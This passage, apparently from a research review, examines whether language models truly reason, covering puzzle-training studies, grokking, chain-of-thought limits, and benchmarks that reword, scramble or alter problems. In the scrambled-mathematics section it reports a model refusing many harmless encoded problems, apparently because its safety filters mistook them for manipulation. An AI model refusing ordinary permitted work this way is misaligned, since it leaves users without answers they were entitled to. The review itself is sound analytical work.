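To see what answers-only training had changed inside Llama, Xie and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input. They gave the model 200 true and 200 false statements about puzzles and fitted a probe to each layer. The probes separated true from false almost perfectly around layers 14 and 15, and much better than in the model before fine-tuning. For puzzles with more people, the separation appeared in later layers, perhaps because the model needed more computation. However, the researchers scored each probe on the same 400 statements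 they had fitted it to. A probe with thousands of inputs can fit 400 examples and still fail on new ones, so near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence by itself. The differences between layers, and between the model before and after training, are better evidence.

Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers, by flipping the roles of one or more randomly chosen people in every solution. Llama still improved on unseen puzzles. They suggest that it learnt from the roles that remained correct, but a five-person answer had only two of these on average, if every number of flips was equally likely. Llama may partly have learnt how to set out a full answer, although the test prompt already included an example. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all of its five-person training answers were wrong, and it got worse at smaller puzzles. It did improve when at most half of them were wrong. Its gains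 therefore depended on the content of the answers, which makes it better evidence than Llama that models can learn from answers alone.

It is hard to tell which puzzles a model solves by memory. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a model that had solved a training puzzle would still solve it after the puzzle was slightly altered, using the text of the puzzle, its solution steps and the model's response. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.63 when GPT-4o mini had been trained on answers and 0.79 when it had been trained on solution steps.

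Xie and colleagues leave open whether the models learnt "shortcut rules" that solve only some of the puzzles. All of their puzzles, including the altered ones and those of other sizes, came from one generator, so a regularity in how the generator builds statements could help the models on every test they ran.

### The same problems drawn two ways

An earlier experiment shows why the generator matters. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018, on problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists facts ("Alice is smart") and if-then rules, then asks whether another adjective must apply to Alice. The adjectives' meanings don't affect the answer, the sentences follow a fixed template, and no problem needs more than six reasoning steps.

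BERT is large enough for this task. The researchers proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem of up to n − 2 steps. They set the weights by hand so that each layer after the first applies the rules once, and the resulting model, with BERT's usual twelve layers, made no errors.

They then trained ordinary BERT models on problems sampled in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out which adjectives follow. The "labels first" method decides at random which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any problem in the family. The table gives accuracy in per cent by number of steps. Guessing would give about 50.

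| Training | Test | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model that had learnt to chain rules would do well in every row. The model trained on both kinds of data scored highly on both, but its accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly altered the labels-first method.

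Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features, meaning simple properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable conclusion unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable conclusions. In the rules-first data, the answer was usually "true" when there were more than 40 rules. This correlation follows from the logic itself rather than careless design. The researchers could balance the data to remove it over most of the range, but they argue that there are countless such features and that removing them all at once is infeasible.

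Fresh test problems from the same generator can't expose this kind of shortcut, because the correlation holds in them too. BERT is very small by current standards and had to answer without writing any steps, so we can infer little about today's models from these accuracy figures. But the same flaw in the test design applies to the 52% on Knights and Knaves. Testing on puzzles from a second generator would show how much of that score depends on the first.

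### Rules that come late

How long a model trains can also determine whether it memorises or learns a rule. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small models from scratch to combine two facts without writing any steps. For example, given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, the model has to complete "Barack's wife was born in". The experiment used 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, plus many of the conclusions that follow from pairs of facts. The researchers held back some conclusions for testing and kept 5% of the facts out of all the training conclusions.

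After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training items right but had never exceeded 9.2% on the held-back conclusions. When training continued for about fifty times as long, accuracy on those conclusions rose to almost 100%. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. Scores on the training items were nearly perfect throughout, so they did not reflect the improvement.

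Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. This run had about 274,000 training conclusions, or 7.2 for each fact that could appear in one. To memorise everything, the model has to store these conclusions and the 40,000 facts. To apply the rule, it needs at most two copies of the facts, or 80,000 items, because it looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. The model memorises first because that is quicker to learn, but training also favours simpler solutions, so it gradually moves to the rule. With 18 conclusions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on unseen conclusions before it had finished fitting the training data.

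The rule still failed when the model had to combine two facts that had only appeared separately in training. Accuracy on these pairs stayed at zero even after two million training steps. Nothing in training led the model to store a second copy of those facts in its upper layers, so it couldn't retrieve them there for the second step of the inference. On a different task, comparing the attributes of two entities, the models did generalise to such facts.

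*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in a design meant to close this gap by reusing the same layers. After a trained model was taught new facts, it could often use one as the first step of a two-step question but not as the second. The researchers also produced "fake" grokking, in which accuracy on unseen questions rose late but the model did not reach its answers through the intermediate entity. A sudden rise in test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model has started to apply the intended rule.

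Models do much better when they write out the intermediate step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment on the same task, models trained to name the middle entity first scored nearly 100% on the set-aside facts. The gap therefore arises when models combine facts without writing out that step, and a benchmark that allows written steps may never reveal it.

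### New combinations of known steps

Writing out reasoning steps also has limits. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string.

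The model was right every time on combinations it had trained on. The researchers then trained it on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, the second operation applied twice. It got 0.01% of the test cases fully right. It wrote the intermediate steps correctly but gave the wrong answer, apparently because it finished as it would for the most similar pair it had trained on. In another test, the model trained on the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. Its answers were all right, even though its written reasoning was wrong every time. The order doesn't affect the result, so the model could copy the familiar steps and still reach the right string.

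Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and becomes unreliable when problems depart from them. They support this with a mathematical bound, in which the expected test error is at most the sum of the training error, a term that grows with the difference between training and test data, and a term for sampling error. Because this is only an upper limit, it is also consistent with a model that has learnt the rule and has a low error however different the test data is. The evidence for the claim therefore has to come from the experiments.

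In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke replied to the paper's first version, objecting that its model, with only about 600,000 parameters, was far too small to show how large reasoning models behave. He also argued that applying fixed operations is computation, while reasoning requires choosing between approaches and changing course. Finally, he said the paper's standard for models was an ideal that people don't meet either, since human experts also do badly outside their field.

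The current version of the paper largely answers the objection about model size. Models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and existing models with 8 and 14 billion that were fine-tuned, show the same pattern. The objection about computation seems weaker to begin with, because applying a known operation twice is easier than choosing between approaches. A model with a general procedure for following instructions should be able to do it.

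A better objection is that the training data hardly required the model to learn such a procedure. With only two operations and three pairs, it could succeed by learning each pair separately. Wang and colleagues used 200 relations and many thousands of conclusions, and their models did learn to combine facts in unseen ways, within limits. Zhao and colleagues also found that the model quickly learnt the missing pair when about 1.5 in 10,000 fine-tuning examples contained it. They take this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns. It could equally mean that the model had most of what it needed and lacked only evidence that the operations can combine freely.

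Small models can also learn to rely on the steps they write. Zhong (2026), in *emergent reasoning*, describes small models trained on two-step sums with the intermediate result written out. A model could ignore the written step and work out the final answer from the original sum. But when the training data contained little or no noise, changing the numbers in the written step usually changed the answer, so the model was using it. The sums were all of one type, so the result doesn't show that the models could handle new combinations.

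### From puzzles to other tasks

A model that learned to reason in general from puzzles should also get better at other kinds of problem. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Domains Interact* with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. In separate runs, they trained it by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one of four areas: Knights and Knaves, a collection of 36 other puzzle types, mathematics and science. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the start and end of each run.

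| Trained on | Knights and Knaves | Other puzzles | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 |
| Other puzzles | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 |
| Mathematics | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 |
| Science | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 |

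After training on Knights and Knaves, the model almost mastered those puzzles but barely improved on the others. The others were hard for it even with direct training, so this alone isn't strong evidence of narrow learning. The reverse test gives stronger evidence, because training on 36 other types of puzzle raised the model's Knights and Knaves score by only 13 points, even though it could clearly learn to solve them.

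Every kind of training raised the mathematics score by 18 to 26 points, so the gain of 24 points may not be evidence of broad transfer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learnt a lot of mathematics before these runs and that any of the runs could bring it out. Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. The science scores are some evidence for this, since the model started well below the 25% that guessing would give on GPQA's four-option questions. It was still below 25% after training on Knights and Knaves.

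Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, studied whether puzzle training transfers to much harder mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on four types of grid puzzle, with no mathematics in this stage of training, and tested it on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. This measure is less affected when a model just becomes more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

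The model solved 16% of the problems at first, 23% after training on a stronger model's written puzzle solutions, and 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the puzzles. A variant of reinforcement learning that also rewarded unusual correct solutions reached 36%. The model had rarely checked its work or tried out hypotheses in mathematics before the first stage, but did both far more often afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced longer runs of calculating and checking but cut backtracking by 80%, while the variant kept more of it.

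This is better evidence that something learnt on puzzles carries over, because the extra solutions come with a visible change in how the model works. But the first gain came from imitating a stronger model, whose habits might have helped whatever the subject. Each later step added only six or seven solved problems out of 100. Maniparambil and colleagues also chose a model that already knew a good deal of mathematics, and they attribute the improvement to better search and checking. These help with many kinds of problem, but a model can search and check well and still lack the rule that a particular problem requires.

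## The same logic in different words

The companies behind most leading models publish neither the models nor their training data, so outside researchers cannot repeat the training experiments on them. But researchers can edit the test questions and see whether the answers change as they should. A simple problem might state that every cat is a carnivore and that Fae is a cat, then ask whether Fae is a carnivore.

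Rewording the premise as "nothing is a cat without being a carnivore" leaves the answer as yes, and so does adding that Fae sleeps in a blue basket. Changing "every cat" to "some cats" alters the text less than the rewording does, but the answer becomes "cannot tell". A model that applies the rule should answer correctly after all three edits, but a drop in accuracy means something different for each.

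| Edit | Right answer | What a drop may show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Same | The model relied on the usual wording | The new text is harder to read or means something else |
| Changed condition | Different | The model used the familiar solution anyway | The new problem is harder |
| Irrelevant fact | Same | The model can't tell which facts matter | A sensible reader might think the fact matters |

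Changing only the names or numbers in a question is a milder edit, because the answer may change but the method doesn't. Much of the best-known work on edited questions uses arithmetic or competition mathematics, so it provides only indirect evidence about logic.

### Rewording logic puzzles

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rewriting method called Logifus and uses it to build a benchmark of 1,108 questions. The 272 logic questions come from FOLIO, with the premises simplified and then obscured by double negations and similar constructions. Another 300 questions describe family relationships in a roundabout way, and 252 give walking directions with added detours that cancel each other out. The remaining 284 are number series with some numbers replaced by planet names or long codes. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after rewriting,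 without worked examples in the prompt. For the family puzzles, it uses the more complicated of two rewordings.

| Task | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 98 → 56 | 92 → 68 | 82 → 69 | 86 → 74 |
| Family relations | 52 → 45 | 69 → 41 | 49 → 21 | 57 → 27 |
| Number series | 77 → 60 | 60 → 57 | 28 → 6 | 24 → 4 |
| Directions | 64 → 44 | 62 → 45 | 29 → 17 | 29 → 14 |

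Borah and colleagues report that GPT-5 lost 27% of its original score on average, o4-mini about 21% and GPT-4o about 48%. They conclude that models rely heavily on surface patterns. The number series are weak evidence for this, since a model has to decode the planets or codes before it can look for a pattern. The logic questions are closest to what a reasoning benchmark should measure, but their results are odd, because GPT-5 scored highest of the four models on the original questions and lowest on the reworded ones.

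One of the family puzzles suggests a possible reason. In the original, V points to a boy and says he is the son of the only son of V's grandfather.

1. The grandfather's only son is V's father.
2. The boy is a son of V's father, so he is V's brother.

In the reworded version, the boy is the son of the only son of V's great-grandfather's only grandson.

1. The great-grandfather's only grandson is V's father.
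2. The only son of V's father is V, assuming V is male.
3. The boy is therefore V's son.

GPT-5 answered "son". The answer key still says "brother", so Borah and colleagues counted this as an error and attributed it to an unjustified assumption that V is an only son. But the reworded text states that V is an only son. The editor probably meant "my great-grandfather's only grandson" to replace the whole phrase "the only son of my grandfather", and left in "the only son of" by mistake. The edit changes both the meaning and the difficulty for a human reader, who now has an extra generation to trace. Tracing it correctly leads to an answer that is marked wrong, and a reader who skims the sentence and recognises a familiar type of puzzle may well say "brother" and get the mark.

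Two more of the four GPT-5 errors that Borah and colleagues print in full involve a similar fault in the rewording. In a logic question, the original premise says that any game selling more than a million copies enters a Top 10 list. The reworded premise says that selling a million copies is necessary for a place on the list, which reverses the implication. GPT-5 pointed out that high sales were therefore not enough to put a game on the list. In a directions puzzle, the reworded version omits that two people set off in opposite directions. Only the fourth error is clearly the model's own, since GPT-5 worked out the missing number in a series but then gave a later one as its answer.

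We can't tell from four hand-picked examples how common such faults are. Borah and colleagues checked the logic questions with a theorem prover, had two people review every rewording, and report that two human evaluators scored up to 99% on both versions. Suppose GPT-5 reads the reworded logic questions as well as it read the originals, but a share f of the rewordings flips the correct answer between true and false. Its expected score is then 0.98 × (1 − f) + 0.02 × f, so f would have to be about 0.44 to explain the drop to 0.56. It seems unlikely that so many faulty questions got past the checks, so the wording probably did cause real errors. But if only one rewording in ten were faulty, that alone would lower the score by nearly 10 points.

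Faulty rewordings also lower scores most for models that follow the text closely, which may partly explain why GPT-5 fell below GPT-4o. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the rewordings. Either way, the 42-point drop probably overstates how sensitive GPT-5 is to wording.

### Respelling an unfamiliar language

Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, took more care to keep the edited problems as hard as the originals, and tested the edits on people. They started with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences in a language that few contestants know, with translations, and asks the solver to work out the grammar and translate something new. These puzzles mainly test whether a solver can infer rules from examples, whereas most logic benchmarks state the rules.

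The researchers respelled the language in each problem by swapping letters according to rules written for that problem. In Turkish, for instance, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. Swapping letters at random would destroy this pattern, so the respelling keeps these vowels in their pairs and only exchanges one pair for another. A solver who reasons from the examples can still follow the same steps, but a model that knows Turkish can no longer use that knowledge. With up to six respellings per problem, the benchmark has 6,995 sub-questions.

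Khouja and colleagues tested 15 models or model settings. The best score was about 59% on the original spellings and 48% on the new ones, where GPT-5 scored highest. Some of the largest drops were on problems in widely spoken languages. The average score across models fell by 59 points on both a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and by 57 on an Italian one.

This suggests the models' knowledge of the languages raised their original scores. In a separate test, the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still got 8% right in the original spelling, compared with 2% after respelling, and sometimes it simply translated the sentence, for example into correct Welsh. Memorised answers can't explain the whole gap, because scores also fell after respelling on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online, from 25% to 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning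 and from 16% to 9% for GPT-4o.

So the drop here is better evidence about the original scores than about the models' inferences. A model that knows Finnish can use that knowledge to translate correctly without doing the reasoning that the puzzle is meant to test. The score on the respelled problems is therefore the better estimate of that reasoning.

It may still be a slight underestimate, because unfamiliar spelling can itself make a problem harder. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 monolingual English speakers with degrees and randomly gave each person one of six easy problems in either the original or a new spelling. They averaged 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. The difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.041 in a one-sided test, and 0.059 after adjusting for which problem each person had). People found even these problems very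 hard, and guessing would have given about 9%.

These people knew little or nothing of the languages, so most of their drop can't come from losing the use of that knowledge. Khouja and colleagues suggest that the strange spellings put people off, and note that people given respelled problems tended to spend less time on them. They give two figures for the models' average drop on the same six problems, 8.6 and 12.8 points, but report that reasoning models lost about as much as people did. The reasoning models' drop on these problems is therefore not evidence that they depend on familiar text more than people do.

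Another possible cause is specific to language models. Text is split into chunks called tokens, often whole words or common word parts, before a model processes it. This step, called tokenisation, may break an unusual spelling into unhelpful chunks. Khouja and colleagues tested this with one multilingual model, Aya-23-35B, by splitting the puzzle language into single characters or putting dashes between the characters. Neither change improved the model's scores, and they conclude that tokenisation does not explain the gap.

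The evidence for this is thin. Under normal conditions, the model scored 8.7% on the original problems and 5.0% on the respelled ones. With dashes, it scored 5.1% and 4.5%, so most of the gap disappeared because the original problems became harder. We would expect this if familiar chunks gave the model part of its advantage on the original spellings. A repeat with a stronger model would be more informative.

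The respellings also show how stable a model's answers are. GPT-5 averaged 48%, but it scored 29% when only each question's worst version counted. This measure resembles robust correctness but is stricter, because the model must answer as many as seven versions correctly instead of two. A model that was right 80% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 21% of the time. A model can therefore score low on this measure without depending on particular spellings.

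### Scrambled mathematics

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) went further and scrambled the whole text of a problem. They applied 13 transformations to AIME mathematics problems from 2024 and 2025, without changing the numbers or the answers. Some were mild, such as inserting "not not" before adjectives and numbers. Others reversed the order of the words, wrote the text back and forth across a grid, or interleaved two problems letter by letter. For every transformation except "not not", the prompt included instructions for undoing the change. They sampled eight attempts per problem from each of three commercial models and 16 from each of five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

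Accuracy dropped by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is strong evidence that these models do not need a problem to be in its usual form to solve it. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, which could look like a failure of reasoning, but most of the drop came from refusals to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the scrambled text triggered its safety filters because it resembled an attempt to trick the model.

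Average drops among the open-weight models reached 54%. All the models coped fairly well with substituted words, but the open-weight ones did worst when the change split words into separate characters. Golikov and colleagues take this as a sign that these models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. But a model has to decode the problem before solving it, and decoding may be most of the difficulty. On the same 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns, so the layout must account for the difference.

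Decoding also makes responses longer. The researchers capped each response at about 32,000 tokens and counted any that reached the cap as wrong, so a model could fail a problem by using too many tokens to unscramble it. To study the effect of length without scrambling, they gave models several ordinary problems in a row and marked only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on that problem than when they solved it alone. Some of the drop on scrambled problems may therefore come from how much text the model writes before it starts on the mathematics. Asking the models only to restore the original text would show how often decoding fails.

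### Changed conditions

Rewording a problem doesn't change its answer, so a rewording test can't detect a model that recognises the problem and recalls the answer. Changing a condition so that the answer also changes can detect this, as in the altered Knights and Knaves puzzles of Xie and colleagues.

An early example with large models was *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which introduced counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules. For example, a model can be asked to add in base 9, where 14 + 15 is 30 instead of 29. GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 were tested on 11 tasks, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). All three did substantially worse under the unfamiliar rules, though mostly better than chance.

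*Reasoning or Reciting?* also checked whether the model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually passed this check and still did worse on the task, so misunderstanding the rule can't explain most of its drop. The swapped-role puzzles of Xie and colleagues had no such check. However, a person who understands base 9 will also add more slowly and less accurately in it than in base 10. The drop shows that the models' skill worked better in practised conditions, but it was not limited to them, since the models still scored above chance.

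Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, applied the idea to competition mathematics. Twelve annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two slightly edited versions of each of the hardest problems from MATH, a popular benchmark. The first version changes the answer but not the method, often by changing a number. The second makes the original method fail. The researchers tested 18 models on the resulting two sets of 279 problems each. The table shows the accuracy of four models in per cent.

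| Model | Original | Same method works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The two reasoning models' scores hardly changed when the original method still worked, so the models had not just memorised the answers. But o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on problems where that method no longer worked than on problems where it did.

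In one problem, ten people sit round a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The original asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 10/120, or 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in a particular order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. Of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, 20 qualify, because the second presenter can sit in any of ten seats, with the other two on either side in two possible orders. The answer is therefore 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as if it were the old one.

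This edited problem is clear, but it is a little harder than the original because the order now matters. The edited set as a whole is also harder, since Huang and colleagues asked for edits that require more advanced methods. Some of the drop would therefore occur even in a model that never confused the new problems with the old ones.

To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors to memorised methods or assumptions, and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With samples this small, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%. In one case, o1-mini solved the equation correctly but then listed every solution, as the original problem required, when the edited version required only the smallest. It made this mistake in a quarter of its attempts.

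The researchers also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model when the same method still worked. On problems that needed a different method, it helped models solve some they had previously got wrong but misled them on others they had got right, and for most models the net gain was under five points. A person given a worked example that almost fits might be misled in the same way.

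A better test would change a condition without making the problem harder. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to this with RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark of school-level problems with subtly altered conditions. A comparable change would be to give the farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river a boat with room for all three, and ask for the smallest number of crossings. The answer is then one, and a model that gives seven, the answer to the original puzzle, has ignored the change.

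On RoR-Bench, the edits cut the performance of some leading models of the time by more than 50%. The problems are elementary, so greater difficulty is a less convincing explanation than it is for the MATH edits. But a reader who sees a famous puzzle with one odd detail may suspect a typing error and answer the usual version. *Recitation over Reasoning* acknowledges that a good fix should not make models too strict about typos. An instruction to take the wording literally would remove most of that doubt, but neither extra instructions nor worked examples solved the problem, so suspected typos probably aren't the main cause. Newer models may do better.

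### Irrelevant facts

The best-known test with irrelevant facts uses school arithmetic. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned questions from GSM8k into 100 templates, so that a program could fill in different names and numbers. They reported three results:

- Scores varied noticeably between versions of the same question that differed only in names and numbers.
- Scores fell when the numbers changed.
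- Scores fell much further, by up to 65%, when a question contained an extra clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 94.9% to 63.0% with the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and do not genuinely reason.

Suppose a shop sells 30 apples on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are unusually small. How many apples did it sell? The answer is 50, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 45. It might do this because school problems usually mention a quantity only if the solver needs it. But people also expect a question to contain only what matters, so they may wonder whether the small apples count and decide that the questioner would not have mentioned them unless they affected the answer. Scoring 45 as a failure of reasoning assumes that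 the intended answer is obvious.

In March 2026, other researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used 1,000 of the original arithmetic questions, ten from each template. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each question. On the 945 usable questions, they found almost the same drop as in 2024.

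They then had another model, GPT-5.5, classify each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It classified only 117 of the 945 (12%) as truly irrelevant. One of these was about a worker taking three unpaid days off in February, in a question about a later month. One of the clauses it rejected was about a review changing three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which plausibly changes the number of points he scored. On the 117 questions with truly irrelevant clauses, accuracy was only 0 to 2 percentage points lower with the clauses than without them, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

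If the clauses resemble those of 2024, much of the original drop came from questions that a sensible reader could also have answered differently. The GPT-4o result makes this more convincing. The replicators used the version that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* came out, so improvements in newer models can't explain why GPT-4o's drop disappeared.

The replication has limits. A machine wrote the clauses, and they may be easier to ignore than Apple's, although the similar drop before the audit suggests that the two sets were comparable. With 117 questions, the replication could easily miss a real drop of three or four points, but not one of 30.

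The audit is less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and passed 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The two agreed only weakly (0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, so the result does not depend on using the stricter one. But both auditors may have removed difficult clauses along with unfair ones. One rejected clause gives last month's sale price for an item whose current price is also in the question. A careful solver should be able to ignore the old price, and a test of whether models can ignore irrelevant facts should include some cases like this. The replication therefore shows that these models ignore plainly irrelevant facts, but not how well they handle irrelevant facts that seem relevant.

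All of this concerns arithmetic word problems, where relevance depends partly on what the questioner probably meant. In a logic problem, a theorem prover can confirm that an added premise doesn't change the answer. The distractors that Saparov and He added to PrOntoQA, such as a sentence about insects in a problem about a cat, are irrelevant in this strict sense. But a prover checks only formulas, so someone still has to make sure that the English says the same thing, which the reworded premise about game sales did not.

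## Changes of prompt and answer format

Researchers can also keep every sentence of a problem but rewrite the instructions, add worked examples, shuffle the premises or answer options, or run the model in different software. None of this alters what follows from the premises. If a model's score changes, the cause may be a weakness in the model or in the way researchers collect and mark its answers.

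### Marking the answers

Several studies had reported that small changes to a prompt could greatly shift a model's score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this shift came from how the answers were marked. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the wording of the instructions and details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers.

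They scored the multiple-choice questions in two ways. The conventional method takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't write one. In the alternative, the model replies freely, and a second model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) checks whether the reply matches the correct answer.

Google's Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge under the conventional method, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the second method. Across four open models, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates was 0.30 under the conventional method and 0.92 under the second, where 1 means the same order every time. Both methods gave stable results on the mathematics benchmark MATH, because its conventional marking program already recognises equivalent expressions.

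For multiple-choice questions, only one of the two methods lets the model write a response, so they differ in more than marking. That may explain some of the added stability. Either way, we can learn little about what Gemma-2 knows from a swing from 25% to 90%.

Whether a particular answer was right often depended on the template, even though the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the total score. Human markers checked 50 questions per benchmark, each answered under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but only 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of those in GPQA, a harder science test. Hua and colleagues did not test a logic benchmark, so their result doesn't overturn older logic studies, but it is a reason to check how those studies marked answers.

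### The order of the premises

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) adapted SimpleLogic, the collection of facts and if-then rules on which Zhang, Li and colleagues had trained BERT. Every conclusion followed from the premises, and the model had to write out a proof with no invalid steps, so loose marking is unlikely to explain the results.

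Each problem came in several versions that listed the same rules in different orders. The table shows the percentage of correct proofs for problems that needed 12 rules and contained no irrelevant ones.

| Model | Order used in the proof | Unrelated order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
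| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

A solver can apply each rule as it comes if the rules are listed in proof order, but otherwise it sometimes has to skip a rule and come back to it. The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule did not apply yet, they often made up the missing fact. GPT-4-turbo invented facts in 1.5% of its attempts when the rules were in proof order and in 10 to 12.5% otherwise. Treating an unproven statement as given is an error of reasoning. But GPT-4-turbo still solved 84% of the problems in reverse order, and a model that could only apply rules in the order listed would have failed nearly all of them.

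Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect in school arithmetic. When they reordered the sentences of 220 GSM8k problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. This drop is probably larger than the real effect of reordering, because of how they chose the new orders. A program helped the annotators by trying different orders until it found one that a model got wrong, and the annotators could use that order if it left the answer unchanged. Selecting for failures would produce a drop even if order made no difference on average.

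In a newer test by Jiang and Zhai, reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, while rewriting "in front of" as "behind" lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by a further 9 to 11 points. However, the premises were already in random order, so the test compared one random order with another and not with proof order. The task also allows the shortcut about the two ends of the line, which needs only one premise, wherever it appears. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether newer models still do better when the premises follow the proof.

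### The answer options

In multiple-choice tests, a model may favour certain positions, such as the first option. To check for this, *DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rotated the four options so that each appeared in every position, and gave credit only if the model was right all four times. GPT-3.5 scored 57.3% on ReClor with ordinary marking and 32.1% with strict marking.

Guessing explains part of this drop. If GPT-3.5 knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it would need to know about 43% of them to score 57.3%, and it would score about 43% under the strict marking. Its actual score was 11 points lower, so on many questions it was more likely than chance to pick the right answer but did not pick it consistently when the answer's position changed.

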